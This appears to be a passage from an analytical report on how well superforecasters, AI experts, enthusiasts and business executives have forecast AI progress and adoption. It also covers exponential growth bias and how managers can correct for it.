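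Superforecasters probably caught up on the other subjects because many of those questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Cautious forecasts do better on such questions, and they also did better on climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

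In both fields, the specialists expected more progress than the generalists, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. We can't tell from the AI results alone whether AI experts knew something that superforecasters didn't, or whether people who work on a technology tend to expect fast progress and AI happened to advance quickly.

Individual members of both groups failed to beat either of two mechanical methods, predicting no change and extending the trend. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate, but there was only weak evidence that it beat predicting no change and no evidence that it beat extending the trend. These results cover all 38 questions, including the slow-moving ones that suit mechanical methods. Still, a manager should find out what extending the trend would predict before paying for superforecasters.

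### What the LEAP panel did with a starting value

Some of the gap in the 2022 tournament may have arisen because superforecasters didn't know what AI could already do. The institute's later panel, LEAP, reduces this problem because organisers show everyone the latest figure. In the first survey, in summer 2025, they told respondents that the best AI model had solved 19% of the problems in the FrontierMath benchmark.

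| Median forecast for the best FrontierMath score | End of 2025 | End of 2027 | End of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 31% | 55% | 75% |
| Public | 27% | 38% | 50% |

Superforecasters and experts gave similar forecasts. The score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, which was above all the median forecasts. This was not a shock, because the typical expert had given a 25% chance of a score above 41.3%. The public's range was too low, with a 25% chance of a score above 35%.

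Over a longer period the forecasts were much too low. By September 2026 the best score was 94%, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The typical expert had given only a 25% chance of the score exceeding 93% by the end of 2030. An expert who was a little low at five months was therefore more than four years off at fifteen months, and most business commitments run closer to fifteen months than to five.

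In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a question that separates respondents' use of a starting value from their sense of how fast AI is improving. Respondents forecast METR's time horizon for an 80% success rate instead of the more widely quoted 50%. They saw that the 80% horizon stood at 1.5 hours on 20 April and estimated the longest horizon AI would reach by the end of the year. They also gave the year by which they thought AI was as likely as not to reach eight hours.

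The middle column below is calculated from their own answers. For example, going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by December means the horizon doubles about every seven months, and at that rate it would reach eight hours in September 2027.

| Median respondent | Horizon at end of 2026 | Eight hours, if that pace continued | Eight hours, as forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | September 2027 | 2030 |
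| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | September 2027 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | December 2027 | 2037 |

The public, experts and superforecasters gave almost the same forecasts for the end of the year. Given a recent figure, the public roughly doubled it, as the other two groups did. The groups' answers diverged when the question required a view of how fast AI improves. The public's two median answers are consistent only if the horizon doubles in eight months and then takes about seven years to double again. Some respondents may really expect progress to stall, but it seems more likely that they answered the second question without checking it against their first answer. Superforecasters came closest to being consistent, though they also expected a slowdown.

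All three groups' median forecasts for the end of the year are already too low or soon will be. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That was already above the public's median for December and within half an hour of the other two groups' medians. Giving people the same starting value makes their forecasts agree, but those forecasts can still be wrong if the value is about to go out of date.

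Later surveys add little on one- to two-year questions. One from the summer of 2026 covered catastrophes, cybercrime and other risks. The next, which the institute describes in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was mostly about 2030 and beyond. It included one forecast for the current year, which was how much money the average US chatbot user would want in return for giving up AI for a month. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said about $450.

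### People who follow AI closely

People who follow AI closely may have a better sense of its pace than superforecasters do. The newsletter AI Digest asked its readers and followers to make forecasts for 2025 about a year ahead, and 421 people responded. Most of them had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less, and half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI compared their answers with the results.

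| Question for the end of 2025 | Starting value | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% | 86% |
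| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 41% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% | 73% |

These are good forecasts for a year in which AI moved quickly. The medians for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. The errors went in both directions, including expecting too much progress on software and far too much public concern. On average, about 77% of the 80% ranges contained the result, which is much better than researchers usually find, because people tend to give ranges that are too narrow. But giving a range was optional, and only about a third of respondents to each question gave a valid one, so those who did may have been the most careful. Epoch AI also raised the OSWorld result from 66% after first publishing it, and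 the hit rate for that question may be based on the old figure.

The FrontierMath forecast by AI Digest's respondents looks better than it was, because some of its accuracy came from a starting value that was too high. These enthusiasts forecast 40%, and LEAP's experts, who answered about half a year later, forecast 31%. AI Digest had quoted OpenAI's own score of about 24% for its o3 model, while LEAP used Epoch AI's lower measurements, which also decided the outcome. The experts actually expected faster progress, with a gain of 12 points in about five months compared with the enthusiasts' 16 points in a year.

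Respondents' revenue forecasts were too low partly because their starting value was too low. The $4.7 billion starting value included a months-old figure for OpenAI, and the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Even if the median respondent had applied the same growth to the correct total, the forecast would have been about $22 billion, well short of $30.4 billion.

The respondents also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in several areas. OpenAI did so in all three areas that Epoch AI could score. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for biological and similar weapons. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% each time. So people who were good at extending a benchmark's trend had no visible advantage on questions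 without one. Three questions are too few to support a firm conclusion, but the result is relevant to managers because their questions often have no trend to extend.

Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected it later. A company choosing someone to forecast next year's agents can therefore ignore that person's long-term expectations for AI.

Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the LEAP panel, compared forecasts from more groups in October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less, and the leaders of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. Todd estimated that what those leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months to arrive. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion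 by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

Todd also underestimated how fast AI would improve. He predicted that AI would score 23% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026. That was well above the average forecast of every LEAP group, but AI reached 53% a year early. The respondents with the most technical knowledge did no better on mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one, with a computer-checked proof. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

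Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. This and the AI Digest respondents' overestimate of public concern suggest that close knowledge of AI matters more for questions about the technology than for questions about how voters, employers and economies respond to it.

### Whether the comparison is fair

A group that always expects fast progress will look skilled whenever progress is fast. Todd admits that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and that many of Todd's forecasts were a compromise between the old trend and the new one. If progress had slowed, those forecasts would have been too high, superforecasters would have done better, and the company leaders would have looked foolish.

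The accuracy of AI researchers' forecasts has depended heavily on the period. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back at forecasts that 352 researchers had made six years earlier about 32 milestones, and judged their overall sense of the pace "just right". Similar researchers were then wrong by almost 30 years about mathematics. It seems more likely that researchers expected steady progress throughout, and were right while progress was steady, than that their judgment got worse.

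The choice of questions also makes forecasts of AI progress look too slow. Events can prove a forecast for the end of 2026 too low at any time, but nobody can prove it too high until the date arrives. A comparison made in October therefore counts only the misses that were too low. Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue by the end of the year may turn out to be far too high, but it wasn't yet a miss. Similarly, the Olympiad question in the 2022 tournament counted as resolved because AI had already won gold. If AI had failed in 2025, the question would have stayed open, and the superforecasters would have received no credit for their low probability. The three benchmark questions don't have this problem, because there is a score to report whether progress is fast or slow.

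*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) measures this bias in 2,018 events from Metaculus. Only 35 had resolved before a deadline that was still in the future, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events, relative to the forecasts, by 1.47 percentage points. The effect was small because most of the 2,018 deadlines had passed, and it would probably be larger in a list of AI forecasts for 2026, 2027 and 2030, where most deadlines are still ahead.

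Early scores can also make forecasters look better than they are. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) reports that in 2019 a largely non-specialist crowd on Metaculus had an average Brier score of 0.146 in a year-long tournament with 100 questions about AI, clearly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Many of the questions were still open at the time, so the score is weak evidence of how the crowd did on the slower or harder ones.

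These comparisons are also limited because all the respondents chose to take part. AI Digest's readers are unusually interested in AI. LEAP recruited its "public" largely from people who had been highly engaged in the institute's earlier studies, and it pays them. None of the comparisons includes managers as a group. A typical executive with twenty minutes to spare may do worse than LEAP's public, or may do better on questions about work.

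These objections weaken the ranking of groups more than they weaken the finding that superforecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress. A skilled forecaster in 2022 should have given fast progress a reasonable chance, even without predicting it. Superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, which is low but not absurd if this was a single unlucky case. The FrontierMath forecasts of 2025 then underestimated progress again, with new questions, an up-to-date starting value and three more years of evidence.

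### What a good general forecaster can add

The most direct test would measure how well people with a known forecasting record on other subjects predict AI progress. Murphy and colleagues came close to this by comparing the AI forecasts of members of LEAP's public sample whose accuracy they had measured in earlier studies. If general skill gave people a better sense of AI's pace, the accurate forecasters should have expected noticeably faster or slower progress than the inaccurate ones, but their forecasts hardly differed. Across the questions, the correlation between past accuracy and the forecast ranged from −0.2 to 0.27, and even the largest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in answers.

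Where people's forecasting records were related to their AI forecasts, the relationship was weak and its direction varied by question. People with better records tended to expect more investment in AI and more use of it for companionship, while those with worse records tended to expect faster growth in AI-discovered drugs, driverless taxi trips and AI's use of electricity. Those with worse records were also more inclined to think that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize problem, and on that question they were closer to what happened. That is only one question, but it fits the idea that giving low probabilities to dramatic events, a habit that works well elsewhere, makes forecasts less accurate when the event is a technical advance in AI.

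Other habits do seem to carry over. Superforecasters put more work into their answers, writing more than 100 words of reasoning for 47% of their LEAP forecasts, compared with 25% for the experts, though the experts were paid twice as much per survey. Superforecasters also changed their minds more. In 2025 and again nine months later, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. This closed about half the gap between superforecasters and experts. By then, superforecasters also expected the eight-hour time horizon two years sooner than the experts did.

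Given what AI had done in those nine months, superforecasters moved their forecasts in the right direction, though nobody will know until 2040 whether they moved them far enough. They were slow to see the pace of AI progress but then adjusted faster than others, so it would be out of date to describe them in 2026 as the group that doesn't take AI seriously.

For the insurer, a superforecaster would be most useful on the parts of the question that the company can document. Given the 500 claims, today's 40% and last year's figure, they would probably give a sensible range, notice if the probabilities were inconsistent and ask why incomplete files are so much harder for an agent. The company shouldn't rely on the superforecaster's instinct for how much better agents will be by December 2027, and an executive's instinct isn't obviously better. If it hires the superforecaster, it should pay for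 a new forecast every quarter and negotiate a software contract that lets it act on the updates.

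## What executives' forecasts about AI have been worth

Researchers have collected executives' forecasts since 2001, mostly about share prices and sales. They have been able to compare firms' expectations of AI with what happened only in the last few years, and those comparisons mainly cover how many firms use it. The older record is still useful because it covers thousands of forecasts by the kind of people who now have to make forecasts about AI.

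### Share prices

Every quarter, Duke University asked US finance chiefs for the return they expected from the S&P 500 share index over the next year, and for a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the actual return. In *Managerial Miscalibration* (2013), Ben-David, Graham and Harvey compared more than 13,300 of these forecasts with the outcomes. The actual return fell within the range 36% of the time, and only 59% of the time even in the calmest quarters.

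The hit rate is a little unfair to the finance chiefs, because they all forecast the same number and a single crash counts as hundreds of misses. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) reports that none of the 280 people who answered in early 2008 gave a range that included the 47% fall that followed. But the ranges were also too narrow by a measure that doesn't depend on one bad year. They averaged 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of past yearly returns covered 42.2 points.

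The ranges were centred in about the right place but were too narrow. Boutros and colleagues extended the data to 2017 and found that the average forecast and the average return were both about 5%. In the extended data, yearly returns had a standard deviation of 17.1 points, and the ranges averaged 14.3 points wide. If returns followed a bell curve, a perfectly centred range of that width would contain the return about 32% of the time. The actual rate was 31.5%, so narrowness alone can explain nearly all the misses.

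Finance chiefs learned little from being wrong. In more than 4,600 cases, the same person forecast returns, saw the result and forecast again. Their forecast ranges averaged 12.3 percentage points wide, and after a miss they widened the next one by about 2 points. They added 3 points after their first miss and nothing after their ninth. If the increase shrinks steadily in between, nine misses would widen the range by about 13.5 points, to about 26. A range based on past returns would be about 41 points wide.

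Those with the worst early record adjusted least, widening their ranges by 3% after a miss, compared with 24% for those with the best. Boutros and colleagues argue that someone who is very sure that returns vary little needs a lot of evidence to think otherwise, so one miss barely changes their mind. A company that scores its executives' AI forecasts once a year would need most of a decade to give anyone nine misses, and even that might not be enough.

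### Their own sales and staff

Executives underestimate how far off their forecasts will be, even when they are predicting their own firms' sales. *The Micro and Macro of Managerial Beliefs* (Barrero, 2019) examined sales forecasts from the Atlanta Fed's five-scenario survey. The forecasts weren't too optimistic on average. Executives predicted growth of 4.0% and actual growth was 5.4%, a difference that may be due to chance. But their scenarios implied that their forecasts would miss by about 4 percentage points on average, and the actual average miss was about 18. Executives showed this overconfidence at small and large firms, and at public and private ones. The data cover 2014 to 2019, a calm period for the US economy, so a recession can't explain the errors.

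Ben-David and colleagues found that finance chiefs who gave narrow ranges for the stock market also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own firms' projects. Overprecision therefore seems to be partly a personal habit, so a company could identify its most overprecise executives by asking them for ranges on almost any subject.

Executives' ranges are still informative. Altig and colleagues found that executives who were less certain made larger errors. Barrero found that executives underestimated the size of their errors by roughly the same amount however certain they were. So for sales forecasts, at least, adding the same number of points to everyone's range would make more sense than doubling every range.

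These results are compatible with the finding by Yotzov and colleagues that executives' forecasts line up closely with outcomes. Yotzov and colleagues plot averages for groups of firms with similar forecasts, and averaging cancels out most individual errors. For single firms, Barrero found that the forecast accounted for only about 15% of the variation in growth. A central bank that averages a thousand answers can therefore trust the result much more than a company with five executives can.

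Firms' results also tend to differ less than their forecasts. In one set of more than 35,000 sales forecasts from Yotzov and colleagues' surveys, firms that expected 10 percentage points more growth than others got about 5 points more. A company whose own records show a similar pattern could move each executive's forecast halfway towards the average. That works for sales because the average forecast is about right. If all the executives' AI forecasts are too low, the average will be too low as well, and this adjustment won't correct it.

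Barrero also found that executives expect current conditions to last too long. For every extra percentage point of sales growth at the time of the forecast, they overestimated the next year's growth by another 0.2 points. Barrero estimates, using an economic model, that this bias and overprecision together cost a typical firm 2.1% of its value, because managers hire and fire in response to changes that soon fade. The published version of the paper, Barrero (2022), reports the same biases.

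Italian managers seem to err the other way. Ma, Ropele and colleagues (2019), in *A Quantitative Analysis of Distortions in Managerial Forecasts*, found that managers who forecast sales too low one year tended to do so again the next, as if they had paid too little attention to the news. It is hard to know which habit would dominate in AI forecasts. An executive may expect too much after a good year for AI, or keep expecting too little because of an opinion of chatbots formed in 2023.

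### Whether firms foresaw their own use of AI

The most direct test of firms' AI forecasts uses the Census Bureau's business survey, which asks firms whether they use AI now and whether they expect to use it during the next six months. *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July 2026 working paper by Highfill and Samuels, compares the share of firms in each industry that expected to use AI with the share that reported using it six months later. On average, the predictions were within 2 percentage points of actual use, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*.

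An error of 2 percentage points is two-fifths of the total when 5% of firms use AI, and a tenth when 20% do. Between September 2023 and September 2025, the share of firms using AI rose by only about 1.5 points every six months, so someone who always forecast "no change" would also have been within 2 points on average. The 2-point figure alone doesn't show that firms knew anything about their future use of AI.

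Particular periods provide better evidence, and in two of them firms' forecasts were close to the outcome. At the start of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about that many did, according to *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve study (Allen, 2026). Allen's growth figures imply that 5.7% of firms used AI in September 2024, so the share already using it at the start of 2025 was probably 6% or 7%. In late 2025, about 18% of firms used AI, and between 20% and 22% expected to use it within six months, depending on the survey rounds. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues) gives the higher figure. The actual share in the second quarter of 2026 was just over 21%, according to the trade publication TechInformed.

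The table compares firms' expectations with two simple baselines. The trend column repeats the previous year's growth, either as the same number of points or as the same percentage.

| Share of firms using AI | No change | Trend continues | Firms' expectation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 6–7% | 7–9% | 9% | about 9% |
| Spring 2026 | 18% | 20–23% | 20–22% | just over 21% |

Firms' forecasts were clearly more accurate than an assumption of no change both times, and about as accurate as extending the trend. Their one advantage over the trend was that anyone extending it in late 2025 had to choose between 20% and 23%, while firms' answers were already close to the result. But two successes are limited evidence, and the figures for spring 2026 combine growth rates from the Census Bureau's old question with levels from its new one.

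Highfill and Samuels describe a learning curve in firms' forecasts of AI use. At first, AI use grew more slowly than firms expected, then briefly faster, and recently it has matched their expectations. Firms may have learned to judge where AI is useful to them, or AI use may instead have become easier to predict. The Bureau of Economic Analysis says it needs more years of data to confirm the improvement.

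It is also unclear whether firms' early forecasts were too high or too low. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. Starting from the 3.7% of firms that used AI in September 2023, that means an expected share of about 4.6% and an actual share of 4.2%. However, Yotzov and colleagues cite a Census estimate of about 5% for February 2024, which would make the forecast too low. Highfill and Samuels work with industries and whole quarters, so their figures needn't match an estimate for a single month. But the gap is only about half a point, so the choice of survey rounds can determine whether firms look too optimistic or too cautious.

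Because the Census Bureau changed its wording, forecasts made between about May and November 2025 also can't be compared directly with what happened. They were about the old question, but firms were answering the new one by the time the forecasts came due. The evidence that expectations have recently become accurate therefore comes from the months before and after that period.

Accuracy varied greatly between industries. TechInformed reports that firms' expectations in late 2025 were still too low in finance and insurance, the invented insurer's industry, and in professional and technical services. One reason may be that finance had been changing unusually fast. Allen found that the share of financial firms using AI more than doubled in the year to September 2025. But figures for a single industry are less precise. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*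 puts use in finance and insurance at 33.9% in early May 2026 and finds no statistically significant change since December.

An accurate total can also hide inaccurate forecasts by individual firms. Suppose that 18 of 100 firms use AI today, 21 expect to be using it in six months, and 21 then do. The total is right even if the three firms that started using AI are not the three that planned to. Yes-or-no questions can also produce a wrong total when every firm judges its own chances correctly. If ten firms each have a 30% chance of adopting AI, all ten can honestly say that they don't think they will, and about three will adopt it anyway.

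The Census Bureau sends each firm the survey every 12 weeks, four or five times in all, so the Bureau or anyone else with access to the answers could compare a firm's expectation with its own report 24 weeks later. But the person answering may not be an executive and may not know the answer. Toward the end of 2025, 10% to 11% of respondents answered "do not know" when asked about their firm's use of AI.

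### What executives expect AI to do to output and jobs

Executives' forecasts are much harder to check when they are about the effects of AI. Between November 2025 and January 2026, Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. About nine in ten said AI had made no difference to employment at their firm over the past three years, and about as many said the same about productivity, defined as sales per employee. On average, they thought AI had raised productivity by 0.29% over those three years and expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

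US employees answered the same questions in December 2025, and they disagreed with executives about whether AI would add or remove jobs.

| Expected effect of AI over three years | Productivity | Jobs at the firm |
|---|---|---|
| Executives in all four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| US executives | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| US employees | +0.9% | +0.5% |

The fairest comparison is between the two US groups, whose jobs forecasts differ by 1.7 percentage points. Nobody can score either forecast until late 2028. Executives have an advantage because they decide how many people to hire, and UK executives who expected job losses thought about two-thirds of those losses would come from hiring fewer people. Employees can't see those plans. Employees may know more about which tasks AI does well, but that helps them forecast jobs only if executives act on the same information.

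Executives chose from five categories, and 60% of them expected no effect on productivity, so the average of 1.4% does not describe a typical firm. Another 25% expected a gain of less than 5%, and 12% expected a gain of more than 5%. Yotzov and colleagues counted these answers as 2.5% and 7.5%. The 12% contribute 0.9 points of the average (12% of 7.5), so the forecast for the whole economy depends heavily on how large a gain they had in mind. If those executives expected gains of 15%, the average would be about 2.3%.

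The same survey's forecast of AI use already looks too low. Across the four countries, 69% of firms used AI, and 75% expected to be using it over the next three years. In the UK, the only country with an earlier survey, the share had risen from 61% to 71% in about nine months. A gain of six points in three years would be a sudden slowdown from that pace, though growth has to slow as fewer firms are left to adopt AI, and the remaining quarter of firms may have little use for it.

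In *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed nearly 750 US executives, most of them finance chiefs. On average, the executives said that AI had raised output per worker at their firms by 1.8% in 2025 and would raise it by 3.0% in 2026. US executives surveyed at about the same time by Yotzov and colleagues expected AI to raise productivity by only 2.3% over three years.

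Much of the gap comes from the two surveys' different definitions of productivity. Baslandze and colleagues also asked how AI had changed revenue and staff numbers, then calculated the change in revenue per employee. The result was 0.6% for 2025 and 1.8% for 2026, much closer to the results of the other survey, which asked about sales per employee. So the same finance chiefs reported three times as much benefit in 2025 when giving an overall impression as when answering separately about revenue and staff.

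Baslandze and colleagues think that the benefits probably take time to reach revenue. A team that writes better proposals this year, for example, may win the extra contracts next year. They point out that the gain reported for 2025 is about the same as the revenue-based gain expected for 2026, both overall and in each of the four sectors they studied. A one-year delay would produce this pattern, but so would executives overestimating AI's benefits and assuming that the missing revenue will arrive next year.

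The survey at the end of 2026 can help separate these explanations. If the delay is real, finance chiefs should report a revenue-based gain of about 1.8% for 2026. If they report 0.6% again and expect 1.8% for 2027, their forecasts will look more like habitual optimism. Even a reported 1.8% would be weak confirmation, because finance chiefs would still be estimating how much of their revenue came from AI. Their accounts show total sales, but not what sales would have been without AI.

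National statistics offer a rough outside check on the finance chiefs' answers. Luck's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of how much the US economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital, adjusted for how hard firms work their existing staff and equipment. It grew by 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. On a similar basis, the finance chiefs' answers imply that AI added about 0.5% in 2025 and would add 1.5% in 2026. The national figure doesn't support those answers, but it doesn't disprove them either, because other changes in the economy could have cancelled out a gain from AI. A gain of 1.5% in 2026 should be easier to see in the national data than one of 0.5%.

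### When hopes meet results

The longest comparison of hopes with results covers firms that adopted AI between 2016 and 2018. The Census Bureau asked them why they had adopted it, and Highfill and Samuels compared the common reasons in each industry with that industry's later results. Productivity grew faster in industries where firms wanted to expand their range of goods or services. But in industries where firms wanted to automate work, labour's contribution to output growth showed no statistically significant relative decline.

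This is weak evidence about executives' judgment. Many firms may have automated what they intended to, but so few firms used AI at the time that the other firms in each industry would have hidden the effect. The AI of 2017 was also very different from today's agents. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a stated purpose as a forecast. An insurer can successfully install claims software to cut costs and find two years later that costs haven't changed.

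Repeated surveys should eventually provide a better test of these forecasts. Yotzov and colleagues plan to ask their questions twice a year, and the UK answers have already changed. In early 2025, UK executives expected AI to reduce jobs by 0.8% over three years, and by the end of the year they expected 1.4%. The productivity gain they expected rose from 1.5% to 1.9%. These changes don't show that the earlier forecasts were wrong, because the three years aren't over and the later forecasts cover a slightly different period.

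Consultancies also poll chief executives every year. Comparing the share who expected profits from AI one year with the share who report them the next is fair only if the same people answer both times. Otherwise, a fall from 50% to 35% might mean that AI disappointed or that different companies took part. The polls also tend to count how many executives expect any gain, whatever its size, so a company that hoped for 10% and got 1% counts as a success. A consultancy that sells AI projects benefits from headlines about either high hopes or a shortfall that its advice could fix.

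### Which questions to give executives

A six-month forecast of a firm's AI use mostly describes its plans. The software is usually on sale already, the budget may be approved, and the person answering may be the one who decides. A two-year forecast also depends on products that nobody has built yet. Firms' good record at six months is therefore weak evidence of how well they would do at two years, and the forecast of 75% after three years is a reason for doubt.

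None of these studies scores executives' forecasts of what AI systems will be able to do. The stock market forecasts are the closest comparison, since they also concern something executives follow but don't control. They were easier in one respect, because finance chiefs could look up decades of yearly returns. That helps explain why their average forecast was right even though their ranges were far too narrow. The insurer's executives have at most a year or two of results for AI agents on claims, so they may get both their central estimates and their ranges wrong.

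The insurer should therefore ask its operations director when the claims software will go live, which claims it will handle first and whether the company will replace claims handlers who leave. It should give the director's answers more weight than an outsider's on these questions, but less on how soon a better agent will be on sale.

Wider ranges would help, but they can't make up for a poor sense of how fast AI is improving. The director's colleague expected the agent to handle between 55% and 65% of the claims. Making that range three times as wide, which is roughly what the finance chiefs needed to do, would have stretched it to between 45% and 75%, but the agent handled 78%.

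## Why AI progress is misjudged and how to correct for it

People misjudge the pace of AI partly because some measures of it, such as the time horizon, have grown by a roughly constant percentage each month. People extend this kind of growth as if it were nearly linear, a habit psychologists call exponential growth bias.

### How people continue a growing series

The psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first experiments on exponential growth bias in 1975. They showed people a series that grew by a constant factor and asked them to continue it. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report that in one experiment, 90% of participants gave estimates below half the correct value, and two-thirds gave estimates below a tenth of it.

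According to a follow-up paper, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, the participants' answers grew exponentially rather than in a straight line, but by a much smaller factor at each step than the true series. If the true series multiplies by e^b at each step, people multiply by roughly e^(βb), where β is typically below 0.2. For example, if a number doubles at every step, five more steps should multiply it by 32, but someone with a β of 0.2 multiplies it by 2.

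Seeing more of the series didn't help. However, Timmers and Wagenaar found in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* that people made considerably smaller errors when the same process was shown as a falling series, such as land per person rather than people per square kilometre. Even so, only about a quarter of those who worked from numbers got the answer right.

The pandemic prompted researchers to look for better remedies. In March 2020, Schonger and Sele gave an online problem to 459 students of non-technical subjects at Swiss universities (*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, 2020). A country has 974 infections, and each student was told either that the number grows by 26% a day or that it doubles every three days, which is equivalent. Each student then answered one of two questions without a calculator. The correct answers are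 about a million cases and 30 days.

| Description and question | Median answer | Students who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 26% a day. How many cases in 30 days? | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days. How many cases in 30 days? | 256,000 | 67% |
| Grows 26% a day. How long until a million? | 30 days | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days. How long until a million? | 30 days | 21% |

Students did better on the question about time partly because the same misjudgment of growth produces a smaller percentage error in days than in cases. A student who answered 40 days instead of 30 would be a third too high, but steady growth at that pace would produce only about 177,000 cases by day 30, less than a fifth of the right number. But the share of students who underestimated growth also fell by about half or more when the question was about time, and that share doesn't depend on the size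 of their errors.

Knowing about the bias wasn't enough to prevent it. Of the students who had to estimate the number of cases, 83% of those who saw the growth rate and 91% of those who saw the doubling time thought other people's answers would be too low. Most of their own answers were also too low.

A warning worked better in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020). Americans who read three sentences about the bias estimated recent case numbers more accurately than those who didn't. But the sentences also included the fact that cases were doubling every three days, and that fact may have helped more than the warning. In another of the paper's experiments, everyone knew the doubling time and predicted cases 15 days ahead. One group gave only the final figure. The other first estimated cases at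 four earlier points, three days apart, and its final estimates were 2.7 times as large as the first group's.

Managers can easily use the same method. If a time horizon of two hours doubles every six months, an executive can get a two-year forecast without a formula by writing down four, eight, sixteen and thirty-two hours. But Lammers and colleagues note that most earlier attempts to correct the bias failed, and they suspect that theirs worked because everyone was thinking about the virus. The method may work less well for something that gets less attention, such as an agent that processes insurance claims.

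All of these experiments have a more basic limit. Schonger and Sele told their students how fast the cases would grow, but nobody can tell an executive how fast AI will improve. Asking when AI would reach an eight-hour horizon didn't help LEAP's members of the public, who gave a date nearly a decade later than their own short-term forecast implied. Using doubling times and small steps corrects the arithmetic, but the forecaster still has to decide whether the doubling will continue.

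### The dispute over log-scale graphs

On a logarithmic scale, each equal step up the axis multiplies the value by the same factor, so steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. AI researchers often plot progress this way, but it is disputed whether this helps anyone else.

In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021), Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of several invented outbreaks and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. When growth averaged 31% a day, the volunteers' predictions from log-scale graphs were close to correct. At both 31% and 34%, these predictions were more accurate than the ones they made from ordinary graphs. At faster rates, predictions from ordinary graphs were clearly worse only when the axis extended far above the data, which made the early growth look flat.

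Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020), in *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, found the opposite with about 2,000 Americans. Each person saw a graph of US deaths up to 18 April 2020, on either an ordinary or a log scale, and predicted the total a week later. The paper's regressions imply that 41% of those with the ordinary graph gave a figure within the 95% range of a standard statistical forecast, compared with 30% of those with the log graph. The log-graph group tended to guess too high. Only 41% of that group could tell which of two six-day periods had more deaths, compared with 84% of the others.

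The two studies differ in ways that could explain this. Hutzler and colleagues first explained log scales to their volunteers, and the outbreaks in their study were still growing by more than 20% a day at the end. US deaths were rising much more slowly by mid-April, and someone who extends a flattening curve as a straight line will forecast too high. Neither study used AI data or tested managers. The safest choice for the insurer is probably a short table of dates and scores, plus a log graph only if somebody explains it aloud.

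### Why benchmark scores follow an S-curve

A time horizon can keep doubling, but a benchmark score has to stop at 100%. Scores tend to rise slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) models this with one equation:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α reflects how similar the questions are in difficulty. When C is far below D, almost every question is too hard, and an improvement barely raises the score. When C is close to D, each improvement lets the model answer many more questions. Once C is well above D, only the hardest questions are left. The curve is steep if the questions are all about equally hard. Epoch AI fits such a curve to each benchmark in its Capabilities Index and expects benchmarks with steep curves to saturate quickly.

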